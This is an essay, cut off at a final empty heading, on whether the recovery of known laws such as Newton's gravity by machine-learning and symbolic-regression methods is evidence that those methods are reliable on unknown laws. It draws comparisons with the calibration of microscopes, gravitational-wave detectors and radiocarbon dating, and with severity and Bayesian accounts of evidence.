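# Does rediscovering known laws show that a method can be trusted on unknown ones?

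## The inference and its four premises

Law extraction means using a computer to turn data, or the internals of a trained neural network, into an explicit equation or rule. People who build methods for it want to use them on systems whose laws nobody knows, where nobody can check the answers. So they usually start with a known-answer test, a case whose correct answer they already have, and show that the method recovers a law found long ago. Such a recovery is called a rediscovery. The calibration argument is the inference from success on known cases to reliability on unknown ones.

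The practice goes back at least to BACON, an equation-finding program of the 1970s and 1980s that rediscovered forms of well-known laws, as King (2026) recounts in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*. More recently, *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws* (2026) supports a new framework by recovering universal gravitation from data on planets, exoplanets and binary stars. Researchers who build tools for reading the internals of AI systems argue similarly when they check a tool against features they planted in a model themselves.

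### Newton's law from thirty years of orbits

One case illustrates the whole inference. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) tried to recover Newton's law of gravitation from the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons). The data covered January 1980 to January 2013 at half-hour intervals. They set aside the last three years for checking and used the rest to look for the law.

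They began by training a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, to predict the motions. During training, a program compares the function's outputs with the right answers on many examples and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. The trained function may predict very well, but nobody can read a law from its thousands of numbers.

Theirs was a graph network, a kind of neural network for objects with links between them. Each body was a node and each pair of bodies had a link, 465 links in all. A single small network, the edge function, served every link. Its inputs were the displacement between the two bodies and one adjustable number belonging to each body, and its output was a vector that played the part of a force. The program then added up the vectors acting on a body and divided the sum by that body's number to get an acceleration:

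aᵢ = (1/vᵢ) · Σⱼ f(vᵢ, vⱼ, dᵢⱼ)

Here f is the edge function, dᵢⱼ is the displacement between bodies i and j, and vᵢ is the adjustable number of body i. Training tuned f and all the v's together until the predicted accelerations matched the recorded ones. Lemos and colleagues didn't supply the masses, but they built in Newton's second law by dividing force by v to get acceleration, so v serves as the mass. They built in the third law too, by making the forces on the two ends of a link equal and opposite.

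The next step was symbolic regression. Ordinary regression fixes the form of an equation beforehand, a straight line for instance, and fits only its constants. Symbolic regression, as Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences*, searches for the form as well. It combines variables, constants and operations into candidate expressions, and it favors those that fit the data and are short. Lemos and colleagues ran the search on the trained edge function, using 500 samples of its inputs and outputs, and never on the orbits directly. Their program scored each candidate by how much error it removed for the complexity it added over the next simpler one. Out of more than a hundred million candidates, the top scorer had the form

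F = −G · M₁M₂ · **r** / r³

where **r** is the displacement and r its length. This is Newton's inverse-square law, since **r**/r³ has length 1/r².

Fitting a network first greatly reduces the search. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, who developed the parent method, illustrate this in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020) with a law made of two unknown functions, one inside the other. If finding each function requires trying a billion candidate formulas, a joint search has to consider a billion times a billion combinations. Fitting a network to each function first allows two separate searches of a billion candidates each.

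The recovered formula also predicted orbits more accurately than the network it came from. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the edge function with the formula and fitted the masses again, the average error in the masses fell from about 9.1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

The team's conclusion from this grew firmer over time. In the workshop version, *Rediscovering Newton's Gravity and Solar System Properties Using Deep Learning* (2021), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues called the result "a proof of principle" that the method can extract unknown laws. In the 2022 paper, they called it "a validation that our method can discover unknown laws". In the journal version of *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2023), they wrote that the results "demonstrate" this. The body of the 2022 paper is more careful than its abstract. It describes the candidate equations as a narrowed set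 of choices for further experiments and says that the recovery was possible only because of the built-in assumptions.

Even the strongest claim, that a method can discover unknown laws, is not enough for a user, because it is true of a method that succeeds once in a thousand tries. Someone who runs the method on a new system needs to know how often its formulas are right to decide whether to believe the one it produces.

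### What one rediscovery shows by itself

The solar-system result supports some weaker conclusions without any argument about unknown laws. One is that the code works, because a wrong sign in the sum of forces or an error in converting coordinates would probably have made the orbits or masses wrong.

Another premise is that the method can represent a law of this sort, meaning that the right formula lies in the space it searches. Newton's formula needs the distance r, which is the square root of x² + y² + z². The search had only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and no finite combination of those gives that square root. Lemos and colleagues supplied r as an input, so the search could express the formula. It still could not have expressed an exponentially fading force exactly, however good the data.

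The strongest of these modest conclusions is that the method can find such a law under these conditions. A search can miss a formula that is in its search space, because training stalls or because a wrong formula scores higher. This search succeeded with 31 bodies, thirty years of half-hourly data, pairwise forces, Newton's second and third laws built in, and coordinates chosen to suit the problem. The result does not show what would happen if any of these conditions changed.

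### Reliability, and two ways to lack it

A method's reliability is its success rate on a given population of cases. Here that is the target population, the unknown cases on which people mean to use the method. A method might be right nine times in ten on isolated mechanical systems and one time in ten on living cells, so we can't say whether it is reliable without specifying the cases. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) makes the same distinction between ability and reliability for current language models, which sometimes discover laws but do not yet do so dependably.

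A method can miss a real law or report a false one, and the rates of these two errors can differ widely. In an invented example, a laboratory runs a method on 100 systems, 60 of which follow a law short enough for the method to write down. On those 60, it returns the right formula 45 times, a wrong one 10 times and nothing 5 times. On the 40 systems with no such law, it still returns a formula 20 times. The method has found three quarters of the laws, but 30 of the 75 formulas it reported, or two in five, are false.

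The two errors have different causes. Bartlett and colleagues warn that too narrow a search space may exclude the right equation, while noisy or scarce data may produce spurious ones. Widening the space to avoid misses can lead to more false reports, because more formulas are then available to fit the noise.

Recovering Newton's law is a test on one of the 60. It could have shown that the method finds nothing, or finds a wrong formula, where a right one existed. It gives no information about the other 40, which matters for this method in particular because a search that ranks candidates by score will have a top scorer whatever data it gets.

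### The argument, premise by premise

To get from the rediscovery to reliability on a target population, the calibration argument needs four premises:

1. An unreliable method would probably have failed the test.
2. The known laws resemble the unknown ones in whatever the method's success depends on.
3. The reported successes fairly represent all attempts.
4. The procedure used on the unknown case is the one that people tested.

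Therefore the method is probably reliable on unknown laws.

The conclusion is only probable, and each premise can hold to a greater or lesser degree. If one of them is doubtful, the rediscovery is still some evidence that the method can be trusted on unknown laws, but it is weaker evidence.

One premise is that an unreliable method would have failed the test. The severity of a test is how probable failure would have been if the claim under test were false. In the orbital case, the built-in structure had already reduced the problem to finding which function of two masses and a displacement gives the force. That function is short, and the search favored short answers, so a method that did well on compact force laws and badly on nearly everything else could have passed.

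Resemblance is the hardest premise for a user to justify, because it covers everything the success depended on, including things the researchers may not have noticed. Lemos and colleagues report a 2021 test in which they removed one known ingredient, the division by mass, and replaced it with a second neural network that could learn any conversion from force to acceleration. The new model fitted the data about as well as the old one, but the adjustable numbers no longer resembled masses, and symbolic regression no longer gave Newton's law. This can happen because the edge function can learn an arbitrary distortion of the masses and the second network can undo it. The team could not have detected the problem from the quality of the fit. They recognized it because they knew the masses and the law. On an unknown system, they would have had a good fit and a formula, with no obvious reason to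 doubt either.

The orbital study took its trajectories from Horizons, an online service of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). These data are some distance from raw observations, although Makke and Chawla (2025), in *A Perspective on Symbolic Machine Learning in Physical Sciences*, count the study among the very few uses of symbolic regression on experimental, noisy data. JPL's *Horizons System* manual (2022) says the service interpolates the positions of planets and moons from trajectories computed beforehand. JPL's *Description of Orbits and Ephemerides* explains that those trajectories come from relativistic equations of motion, which its staff refine against measurements. Folkner, Williams and colleagues (2014), in *The Planetary and Lunar Ephemerides DE430 and DE431*, describe the same process of fitting computed orbits to observations for the planetary solution that Horizons used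 from 2013 until JPL's 2021 update.

So a theory of gravity had shaped the "observed" data before the network received any, which made the test easier than a real discovery would be. Someone studying a system with an unknown law doesn't have the correct theory to smooth the data and fill the gaps. Nemenman (2020), in *AI theorist?*, makes a similar complaint about AI Feynman, a program that recovered textbook equations with the help of assumptions already known to hold for them. The network's result still isn't circular, because nobody gave it the formula and the computed orbits follow the measured ones so closely that perfect observations would look almost the same.

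Fair reporting is harder to judge from outside. Lemos and colleagues report that they restarted training whenever it stalled at a high error, and that they excluded the stalled runs from their mass estimates. This filter doesn't weaken the argument, because it depends on the fit rather than on agreement with Newton, so a user facing an unknown law could apply it too. However, the workshop paper includes the failed variant without the second law, while the 2022 paper states the assumption but omits the experiment. Someone who read only the later paper would count one success and no failures.

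Cranmer and colleagues give a fuller record, which includes both successes and failures. They trained graph networks in four ways on simulated particles under known forces, and measured how closely the networks' internal signals matched the true forces, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Ordinary training scored below 0.04 on all eight simulations. Training with a penalty that pushes unneeded signals toward zero, which gave the best predictions in most cases, scored 1.000 on springs but 0.004 or less on charged particles. Limiting the number of signals to the number of spatial dimensions scored at least 0.947 on all eight. A paper that reported only the penalty's result on springs would have been accurate but badly misleading about the method.

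Another premise is that the procedure in use is the same one that was tested. After recovering their force laws, Cranmer and colleagues asked whether the strategy would work for unknown laws. They used it to look for a formula that predicts the density around each clump of dark matter in a simulation from the clump's neighbors. They note that the new problem involved no motion and used hand-made features of the data. They also changed the size of the network after tuning it for accuracy. These adjustments are sensible, but each one makes the procedure slightly different from the one that passed the test.

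The procedure includes the people who set it up. Someone chose the logarithmic units, the restart threshold and the division by mass, and for the solar system that person could check every choice against Newton's law. An unknown system offers no such check, so running the same code on it is not quite using the same method.

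## How scientific instruments are checked against known things

Laboratories routinely rely on the calibration argument. A chemist with a new spectrometer, an instrument that separates light into its wavelengths, can first test it on hydrogen, whose spectrum includes a well-known set of lines called the Balmer series. If the lines appear at the right wavelengths, the chemist has more reason to trust the instrument's spectrum of a substance nobody has analyzed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) lists such checks among the main reasons for believing an experimental result. If success on known cases were no evidence about unknown ones, very few measurements could be trusted, so the inference must be sound at least some of the time.

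A law-extraction method is a computer procedure rather than a physical device, but that alone doesn't rule out calibrating it. In *Calibration*, Soler, Wieber and colleagues (2013) surveyed what scientists and philosophers calibrate and found mathematical procedures, models and simulations as well as balances and thermometers. They cite Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher who is willing to extend calibration to the computer analysis that turns raw data into claims about nature. Law extraction is an analysis of that kind.

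### The shrunken grid

In 1800 the anatomist Xavier Bichat would not allow a microscope in his laboratory. The philosopher Hacking, in *Microscopes* (1983), thinks this was sensible. The lenses of the day brought light from their edges and light from their centers to different points, and did the same with red and blue light, so a good deal of what people saw was an artifact, a feature that comes from the instrument or the preparation and not from the specimen. As late as the 1860s, microscopists were still debating whether the globules they saw belonged to living tissue. (They were artifacts.)

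People now trust microscopes to show things that nobody can see in any other way. Hacking's argument for this trust begins with a tiny metal grid that microscopists use to find their place on a specimen. Its makers draw a large grid in pen and ink, with a letter in each square, reduce the drawing photographically until it is barely visible, and deposit metal on the result. Someone who looks at the tiny grid through a microscope sees the same lines and letters that the makers drew. Any of a dozen kinds of microscope will show them, though these microscopes form images by unrelated physical processes.

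This is a known-answer test because people made the disc to have that pattern. Anyone who denies that the microscopes show it correctly would have to suppose that the shrinking produced something other than a grid, and that a dozen different instruments all happened to distort it back into the original drawing, which Hacking thinks only a demon could arrange.

In Hacking's other main example, the answer was not already known. A low-powered electron microscope shows small dots, called dense bodies, in blood platelets. Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that they were artifacts. He photographed slices of platelet through the electron microscope, treated them with a fluorescent stain and photographed them again through a fluorescence microscope. The lettered grid let him find the same piece of the same cell in both pictures. The dots were in the same places, which convinced Skaer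 that they were not artifacts. The first picture was made by electrons passing through the specimen, and the second by light that the stain re-emitted. In Hacking's words, it would be "a preposterous coincidence" if two such different processes kept producing the same false pattern.

Hacking was arguing against Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher who holds that science doesn't oblige us to believe in things we can't observe with our unaided senses. In 1980 van Fraassen had contrasted microscopes with telescopes. We could in principle travel to Jupiter and look at its moons, but we can't shrink to the size of a single-celled animal to look at one. Hacking used the grid to reply that we can shrink something we can already see.

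Van Fraassen answered Hacking in 1985 with two objections, which Kusch (2015) sets out in *Microscopes and the Theory-Ladenness of Experience in Bas van Fraassen's Recent Work*. The first is that the grid argument is circular. The microscope's image is right only if the shrinking preserved the pattern, and part of our evidence that it did comes from looking through microscopes. Hacking in effect concedes this by listing such checks among his reasons for trusting the manufacturing process. The second is that people may have adjusted one microscope until it agreed with another, in which case their agreement is neither a coincidence nor independent evidence. Kusch thinks both objections succeed but reports that Hacking and many other readers were not persuaded. Seager calls van Fraassen's reply "formally correct yet fundamentally unsatisfying".

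Circularity is a smaller worry than adjustment when judging whether an instrument is reliable. We can check photographic reduction by eye down to the smallest size we can see, so doubting the grid means supposing that the process starts to fail just where our eyesight does. Adjustment is a more practical problem because makers do test new instruments against old ones. But it can't easily explain why two microscopes agree on the positions of the dense bodies, since nobody could have tuned them to match positions that nobody had yet mapped.

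Different techniques can also disagree. Dense bodies don't show up under every technique, and such comparisons have exposed mistakes. Electron micrographs of bacteria showed a structure called the mesosome. According to *Do We See Through a Social Microscope?* (Allchin, 1999), the combined evidence of different techniques persuaded microscopists that their preparation methods had created it. A second microscope would not have helped if its users had prepared the bacteria in the same way.

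Hacking also emphasizes that microscopists can interfere with the specimen. They can push a fine glass needle into a cell, turn a screw on a plunger large enough to hold, and watch fluid come out of the needle's tip. If the image were mostly artifact, it would be hard to explain why it changes just as expected. Hacking considers all this excellent reason for belief, but not proof.

### Stand-ins for a signal nobody has detected

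A spectrometer is easy to check because hydrogen is easy to get. An instrument meant to detect something never detected before is much harder to check. If it registers nothing, the thing may be absent or the instrument may be unable to respond to it. *Doing Much About Nothing* (Franklin, 2004) examines how physicists distinguish these two cases. Most often they use a surrogate signal, a known input that stands in for the unknown one. If the detector registers a surrogate of the expected size, it would probably have registered the real signal too.

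The argument works only if the surrogate is adequate, meaning that the instrument responds to it as it would to the real signal. Franklin holds that physicists do argue that their surrogates are adequate, and that making an adequate one can take considerable ingenuity. Sometimes they don't need a surrogate, as when Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked in 1887 for the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists then believed carried light. They expected a pattern of light and dark fringes to shift by four tenths of a fringe, or about 20 divisions on their measuring screw. They were recording changes of three or four divisions, so Franklin concludes that a shift of the predicted size would have been obvious.

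The sociologist Harry Collins doubts that a surrogate can settle a serious dispute. In his argument, which he calls the experimenters' regress, a correct result is one that comes from a working instrument, but if nobody has detected the phenomenon before, scientists can only tell that the instrument works by checking whether it gives the correct result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Collins thinks that scientists eventually get out of this circle by negotiation, and that their careers and interests influence the outcome.

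Collins's main case is Joseph Weber, who reported detecting gravitational waves, the ripples in space and time that Einstein's theory predicts. Weber's detectors were heavy metal bars that a passing wave would set vibrating. Six other experiments found nothing. Weber's critics also fed pulses of known energy into their own detectors, which picked them up. Weber could not detect such pulses, and neither could his critics when they used his method of analysis.

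Collins points out that the test pulses were electrostatic, so someone could dispute whether an electric push on the bar mimics a gravitational wave. He thinks Weber could have held out longer by refusing to accept the test. Weber could even have refused two tests that used gravity itself, one of them with rotating dumbbells, because they relied on the ordinary pull of nearby masses and not on a wave from far away.

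Detection requires a wave to put energy into the bar, sensors to turn the bar's vibration into an electrical record, and a program to pick out events from the noise. An electrostatic pulse replaces the wave and tests the last two steps. Collins is right that this leaves the effect of a wave on a bar untested, but that gap helps Weber less than it seems to. If waves shook metal bars more strongly than the theory predicts, they should have shaken the critics' bars as well, at least where the designs were alike. (Collins denies that the six experiments count as replications of Weber's.) Weber needed a kind of signal that his analysis would catch and theirs would miss, such as a pulse with an unexpected shape or length. To look for such signals, the critics ran Weber's preferred procedure on their own data and searched explicitly for longer pulses, and still found nothing.

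Franklin also answers Collins with evidence that doesn't involve surrogates. The critics exchanged data and programs and confirmed one another's results. Weber admitted a programming error that had produced false coincidences between his two detectors, and he had reported coincidences between recordings made four hours apart. There is no formal rule for how many such problems are too many, but Franklin thinks physicists made a reasoned judgment when they rejected Weber's claim.

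Collins replies that he never called the critics irrational. If so, his position is closer to Franklin's than it appears. Collins shows that no calibration could have forced Weber to give in, which is compatible with Franklin's finding that outsiders had good reasons to side with the critics. A person deciding what to believe needs only good reasons. Boyd, in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics*, adds that calibration need not be circular, because a useful calibration signal differs from the one scientists are looking for and rests on procedures they already trusted. Those procedures rest on others in turn, but in practice the chain stops at assumptions that scientists adopt provisionally.

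Later gravitational-wave teams took surrogates further by adding fake signals to their data without telling their own analysts. In Weber's case, though, the surrogate was useful mainly because it exposed a failure. A procedure that misses a known pulse has a problem even if the pulse is an imperfect imitation, but detecting the pulse is evidence for the procedure only to the extent that the imitation is good.

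### Radiocarbon dates and the curve of knowns

Radiocarbon dating passed its tests against samples of known age and deserved much of the trust that people then placed in it, but its dates turned out to be wrong by centuries for part of its range.

Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, constantly produce a radioactive form of carbon in the atmosphere. Plants absorb it, and animals get it from plants. When an organism dies it stops taking in new carbon, and half of the radiocarbon it contains decays every 5,730 years or so. The age of a sample is therefore

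age = (5,730 / ln 2) · ln(A₀ / A)

where A is the radioactivity of a gram of its carbon today and A₀ is what that radioactivity was when the organism died. A laboratory can measure A. Nobody can go back and measure A₀, so Willard Libby, who developed the method, assumed that it had always been the same as in living things today.

Arnold and Libby (1949), in *Age Determinations by Radiocarbon Content*, tested radiocarbon dating on wood whose age they already knew from tree rings or historians.

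| Wood | Known age in years | Radiocarbon age in years |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas fir from a cave | 1,372 ± 50 | 1,100 ± 150 |
| Egyptian coffin, Ptolemaic period | 2,149 ± 150 | 2,300 ± 450 |
| Palace floor in Syria | 2,624 ± 50 | 2,600 ± 150 |
| Inner wood of a giant sequoia | 2,928 ± 52 | 3,005 ± 165 |
| Funeral boat of Sesostris III | 3,792 ± 50 | 3,700 ± 400 |
| Tombs of Zoser and Sneferu | 4,600 ± 75 | 4,750 ± 250 |

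This was a good test by most standards. The samples came from different places and different kinds of tree. To check for contamination, the team also measured coal from time to time, and found no significant radioactivity in it. Arnold and Libby concluded only that their assumptions were "probably justified for wood up to 4600 years". They had no accepted dates to test against for anything older than 5,000 years, so they planned to look for consistency among many samples instead.

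Reimer (2021) recounts in *Evolution of Radiocarbon Calibration* that the graph of these results became known as the "Curve of Knowns". Libby told an audience at the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings that about ten years after regular dating began, samples from around 3,000 years ago started to look a little too young. The method gave an age of about 4,300 years for Egypt's First Dynasty, while historians expected about 4,800. Libby's group read up on Egyptian history and was not very impressed by the historians' evidence, so it was unclear which side was wrong.

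Tree rings settled the disagreement between radiocarbon dating and historians over the age of Egypt's First Dynasty. Bristlecone pines in the American Southwest can live for more than 4,000 years, and the pattern of thick and thin rings in a living tree overlaps with the pattern in dead logs nearby. Researchers in Arizona matched these overlaps to build a continuous record reaching back about 8,000 years. Radiocarbon measurements on this wood showed that the method made older samples seem too young. After correction, radiocarbon dated the First Dynasty to 4,800 years ago, as the historians had maintained.

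The error was in A₀. *Secular Variations of Cosmogenic 14C on Earth* (Suess, 1986) describes a 1969 curve that reached back to 5400 BC and showed the atmosphere's radiocarbon varying by about 10 percent between its lowest and highest levels. By the formula above, each extra percent in A₀ makes a sample look about 80 years too young, so an excess of only about 6 percent produces an error of 500 years. Libby attributed the excess to a weaker magnetic field around the Earth, which would have let in more cosmic rays. Suess later thought the match with magnetic records was less close than it had once seemed. The correction itself was secure, and it changed the accepted relationship between Bronze Age cultures in Europe and the Near East.

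People extended radiocarbon dating too far beyond its tests, but it was also inaccurate within the range they had tested. By Libby's account, radiocarbon dates begin to drift from true dates at around 1000 BC. The boat of Sesostris and the two tombs are much older than that, so they fell in the range where the method was going wrong. They passed because the measurements were coarse. In *Archaeology and Radiocarbon Dating*, Libby recalled that the errors in those days ran to two or three centuries, and the tombs even came out slightly too old. The test gave good grounds for ruling out an error of a thousand years, but it had little chance of catching one of three hundred.

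The check also depended on the tree-ring dates being right. When the Dutch physicist Hessel de Vries found small variations in the radiocarbon of recent centuries, Libby suggested that the tree-ring dates might be wrong, according to Suess. Collins thought Weber could have defended himself in the same way, by doubting the standard. Libby's defense became untenable because other laboratories found the same variations with other trees. Reimer describes later measurements on Irish and Scottish oak that agreed with measurements on North American fir, although the two laboratories used different kinds of counter. The tree-ring records also needed repairs, and in 1996 a comparison of two German oak records showed that one of them was missing 41 years.

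### Whether law extraction meets the same conditions

The calibrations that worked had three things in common. People had a theory of how the instrument interacts with the object being studied, and the theory didn't depend on what they hoped to find. The inputs changed gradually from known to unknown. And other instruments, with different faults, gave the same result.

The theory of an instrument helps people work out where to look for errors. The optics of a microscope is the same whatever the cell contains, and radiocarbon decays at the same rate in Egypt as in Arizona. Physicists who understood how radiocarbon forms could identify A₀ as a possible source of error, and Libby credits Walter Elsasser and colleagues with suggesting that changes in the Earth's magnetic field would cause errors in the dates. Hacking would give theory a smaller role. He notes that people rightly believed much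 of what they saw through microscopes before Ernst Abbe explained in 1873 how the image forms, and that they kept their pictures of molecules, made with another kind of microscope, after physicists reversed the theory behind it. So people can trust an instrument whose theory is incomplete or even mistaken, if the other checks are strong.

Law extraction has no comparable theory. We can explain mathematically why a formula scores well for fitting the data and being short, but not why the highest-scoring formula should be the law. That requires assuming that the law is short when written with the available variables and operations, which is an assumption about the very thing under study. The Newtonian assumptions behind the solar-system model are safe for a new mechanical system because they have ample support from elsewhere, so the condition is partly met in that case. Nobody has equally well-supported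 assumptions for a method applied to an ecosystem.

Another problem is that it is hard to measure how far an unknown law is from the known ones. Ages lie on a single scale, so an archaeologist can say how far a new sample is from the nearest tested one. Laws differ in many ways, including how many variables they involve, how noisy the data are, and whether anyone has measured the relevant quantities. Even small differences can matter a great deal. The training penalty that worked for Cranmer and colleagues on springs failed on electric charges, although both involve simple forces between pairs of particles.

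Researchers could still establish a tested range for some properties of the data. They could add noise to the planetary data, shorten the record or remove some of the bodies, and note where the method stops recovering Newton's law. Users would learn something from this about how well the method finds other force laws from similar data, much as archaeologists learned something from the 1949 samples about dating wood less than 4,600 years old. Users would learn much less about how well it finds laws of a different form.

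People often adjust an instrument until it gets the known answer, which complicates the check. The physicist Giacomo Morpurgo was looking for particles with a third or two thirds of the electron's charge. At first his apparatus gave charges of every size, which conflicted with decades of evidence that charge comes in whole units. He moved two metal plates farther apart, got whole units, and then reported that he had found no fractional charges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends him, arguing that an apparatus which can't reproduce known charges shouldn't be trusted with unknown ones. That seems right, since any sound apparatus for measuring charge has to give whole units for ordinary matter. But the settings that let a law-extraction program recover Newton's law may be a poor choice for the next system.

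Agreement between methods looks like the easiest condition to meet, since anyone can run a second program on the same data. This guards against programming errors, but two symbolic regression programs usually favor short formulas and may well have the same operations to choose from. If the true law contains an exponential and neither program can use one, both may return the same wrong formula, and their agreement would not be a surprising coincidence. Similarly, two microscopes may show the same artifact if the bacteria were prepared in the same way. Van Fraassen's worry about adjustment also applies. If developers choose and tune their programs by how well they recover the same textbook equations, the programs can be expected to agree on those equations. Agreement on a system that none of the developers used would be stronger evidence.

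Even the masses that the solar-system model recovered are weaker support than they look, because astronomers calculate planets' masses from their gravitational pull. A check with different faults would have to come from outside the original data. One option is to intervene, as in Hacking's example of the needle. Nobody can add mass to a planet to see whether the formula still holds, but in a laboratory an experimenter can change one quantity, keep the rest fixed and compare the outcome with the formula's prediction. A formula that scored well only because it was short and happened to fit the old data would probably fail this test.

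## What a passed test rules out

The calibration argument depends on the premise that an unreliable method would probably have failed the test. Imagine a program that ignores its data and always returns the same formula, the product of two quantities divided by the square of the distance between them. It would return Newton's law of gravitation when given data on planets and their masses, and Coulomb's law, which has the same form, when given data on electric charges. Yet it would be useless for almost anything else. Real methods are much better than this, but a rediscovery supports them only to the extent that a poor method would have missed the law.

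### Severity

The term severity comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, but Mayo (2018), a philosopher of statistics, thinks he never defined it adequately. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) sets two conditions for data to support a hypothesis. The hypothesis must agree with the data, and if it were false, it would very probably not have passed the test so well. A report that a program recovered Newton's law usually establishes the first condition but leaves readers to judge whether the second is met.

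One of Mayo's examples of a test with no severity comes from Duke University, where over 100 patients signed up for trials that used a statistical model to choose each patient's chemotherapy. The model's developers had checked it on cases whose outcomes they knew. But according to a student who reported problems with the work, they had dropped more than half of the samples, keeping those that fitted best. When researchers at another cancer center repeated the check without mixing the test cases into the training data, the model did no better than chance.

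Mayo's example of a severe test is an everyday version of the calibration argument. Before a trip to Britain, Mayo steps on three scales. They agree closely, and each registers three extra pounds when Mayo picks up three one-pound books. After the trip, all three show a gain of four or five pounds, and they still weigh the books correctly. It would be very odd if all three scales weighed the books correctly but Mayo incorrectly, so Mayo concludes that the gain is real. The argument is strong because a scale responds to a pound in the same way whether it comes from a book or a person. We can't take for granted that a discovery method works as well on unknown laws as on known ones.

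Severity depends on the claim as well as on the test and its result, so the same result can test one claim severely and another hardly at all. Recovering Newton's law from thirty years of orbits was a fairly severe test of whether the code could find an inverse-square force in such data, but a much weaker test of whether the method is reliable on unknown laws.

### The likelihood ratio

Bayesians, who use probabilities to express degrees of belief, put the same concern into a formula:

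odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | reliable) / P(pass | unreliable)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. It compares how often reliable methods pass the test with how often unreliable ones do.

Suppose someone thinks a new method has a 0.2 probability of being reliable, which is odds of 0.25, and that reliable methods pass the test 95 percent of the time. If unreliable methods pass 10 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.95/0.10 = 9.5. A pass then raises the odds to about 2.4, which is a probability of about 0.70. If unreliable methods pass 80 percent of the time, the ratio is only about 1.2, and the same result raises the probability from 0.20 to about 0.23.

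The 0.70 depends much more on the pass rate of unreliable methods than on that of reliable ones. Raising the pass rate of reliable methods from 95 to 100 percent would lift it only to 0.71, while cutting the pass rate of unreliable methods from 10 percent to 1 percent would lift it to 0.96. Yet papers that announce a rediscovery seldom estimate how often unreliable methods would pass. Researchers could get a rough estimate by running deliberately bad methods on the same test, including the program that always returns the same formula.

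Adding more easy tests helps less than one might expect. If a method passes ten tests that unreliable methods each pass 80 percent of the time, and the results are independent, the probability that it is reliable rises from 0.20 to about 0.58. But the results are probably not independent. A method that succeeds on one short textbook law because it favors short formulas will probably succeed on the next nine for the same reason, so ten passes would be little more evidence of reliability than one.

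### Where the two accounts differ

Both accounts imply that a pass means little if poor methods pass too. But a Bayesian starts with a prior probability that the method is reliable and uses the test result to update it. Mayo asks how thoroughly people have tested a claim rather than how probable it is. For example, physicists thought the Higgs particle probably existed long before they had tested the claim well, which they did around 2012.

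The accounts also differ on whether it matters how someone got the data. Suppose a developer tries textbook laws one after another, reports every result, and stops when the record looks impressive, which happens at eight successes out of ten. Many Bayesians hold that this is the same evidence as eight successes in a planned series of ten, because the ten results are equally probable either way, whatever the method's true success rate. Mayo objects that a developer who can stop at any point has more chances to get an impressive record by luck. In the standard statistical example, someone who keeps collecting data until a result looks significant is certain to get one eventually, even if there is no real effect.

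Mayo makes a similar objection to hypotheses found by searching the data. A marksman who shoots at a wall and then draws a target around the tightest cluster of holes has not shown any skill. A symbolic regression program does much the same when it picks the best of a hundred million formulas, although its penalty on long formulas gives some protection.

Another objection is that the comparison may leave out rivals nobody has considered. A single white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so it favors "90 percent of swans are white" over that hypothesis by an infinite ratio, but it is only weak evidence that the figure is 90 percent rather than 30. In the calculation above, "reliable" and "unreliable" cover every possibility, but the pass rate for unreliable methods is an average over all the ways of being unreliable, so estimates of it depend on which ways someone considers.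 Someone who thinks only of broken programs will put it near zero, but will put it much higher after considering programs that do well on compact force laws and badly on everything else.

Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022) reply in *A Bayesian perspective on severity* that severity matters to Bayesians too, because tests of hypotheses that make specific, risky predictions can be expected to give stronger evidence. Mayo answers that this helps only in planning a test. Van Dongen and colleagues accept that, once the results are in, their measure of evidence is the same whether or not the test was severe.

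The dispute only partly affects how to judge rediscoveries, because both sides would discount a pass if the developers had adjusted their method until it passed. An unreliable method would nearly always pass after such adjustment, so a Bayesian would put the likelihood ratio close to 1, and Mayo would also say that the pass is no evidence. Bayesians and Mayo still disagree about a developer who reports every attempt and stops when the results look good, but developers who leave out their failures are probably a bigger problem in practice.

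### How a poor method can pass

A large language model may produce Newton's law from memory, whatever the data, because its training text contains the law many times. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues try to separate rediscovery from recall by rewriting landmark discoveries as puzzles without the original technical vocabulary. A model might still recognize the reworded problem, so other researchers invent new laws for their tests.

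A method's design can also contain part of the answer. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) complain that earlier programs for finding physical laws "bake in" the physics. They count the solar-system study by Lemos and colleagues, with its built-in laws of motion, as an example. Building in known physics is legitimate, but passing the test then can't show that the method would have succeeded without it.

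Even a method with no such help can pass if the data fit a wrong law as well as the right one. Yuan and Liu (2026) give an example in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* Suppose a body is pulled toward a center, either by a pull that weakens with the square of the distance, as gravity does, or by one that grows in proportion to the distance, as a spring's does. If the units are chosen so that both pulls equal 1 at distance 1, and the body starts there at speed 1, moving at right angles to the pull, both laws give the same circular orbit with the same timing. A perfect recording of any length would fit both, so a program that returns the inverse-square law does so only because of how it chooses between laws that fit equally well, and it would have returned the same law if the body had been on a spring.

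Releasing the body from rest at distance 2 can distinguish the two laws, which repeating the circular orbit cannot. The initial pull is 1/4 under the inverse-square law and 2 under the spring law, and after 0.4 units of time the two predicted distances differ by about 0.14. If each measurement has a typical error of 0.1, one release is enough to identify the right law about three times in four, and averaging ten releases raises that to more than 98 percent.

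The planets are a better test than a single circular orbit because they orbit the Sun at many distances. Under the spring law, they would all take the same time to complete an orbit. They don't, so the data used by Lemos and colleagues rule out that law, but a test on many bodies can still fail to rule out other rival laws.

### When the answer went into the design

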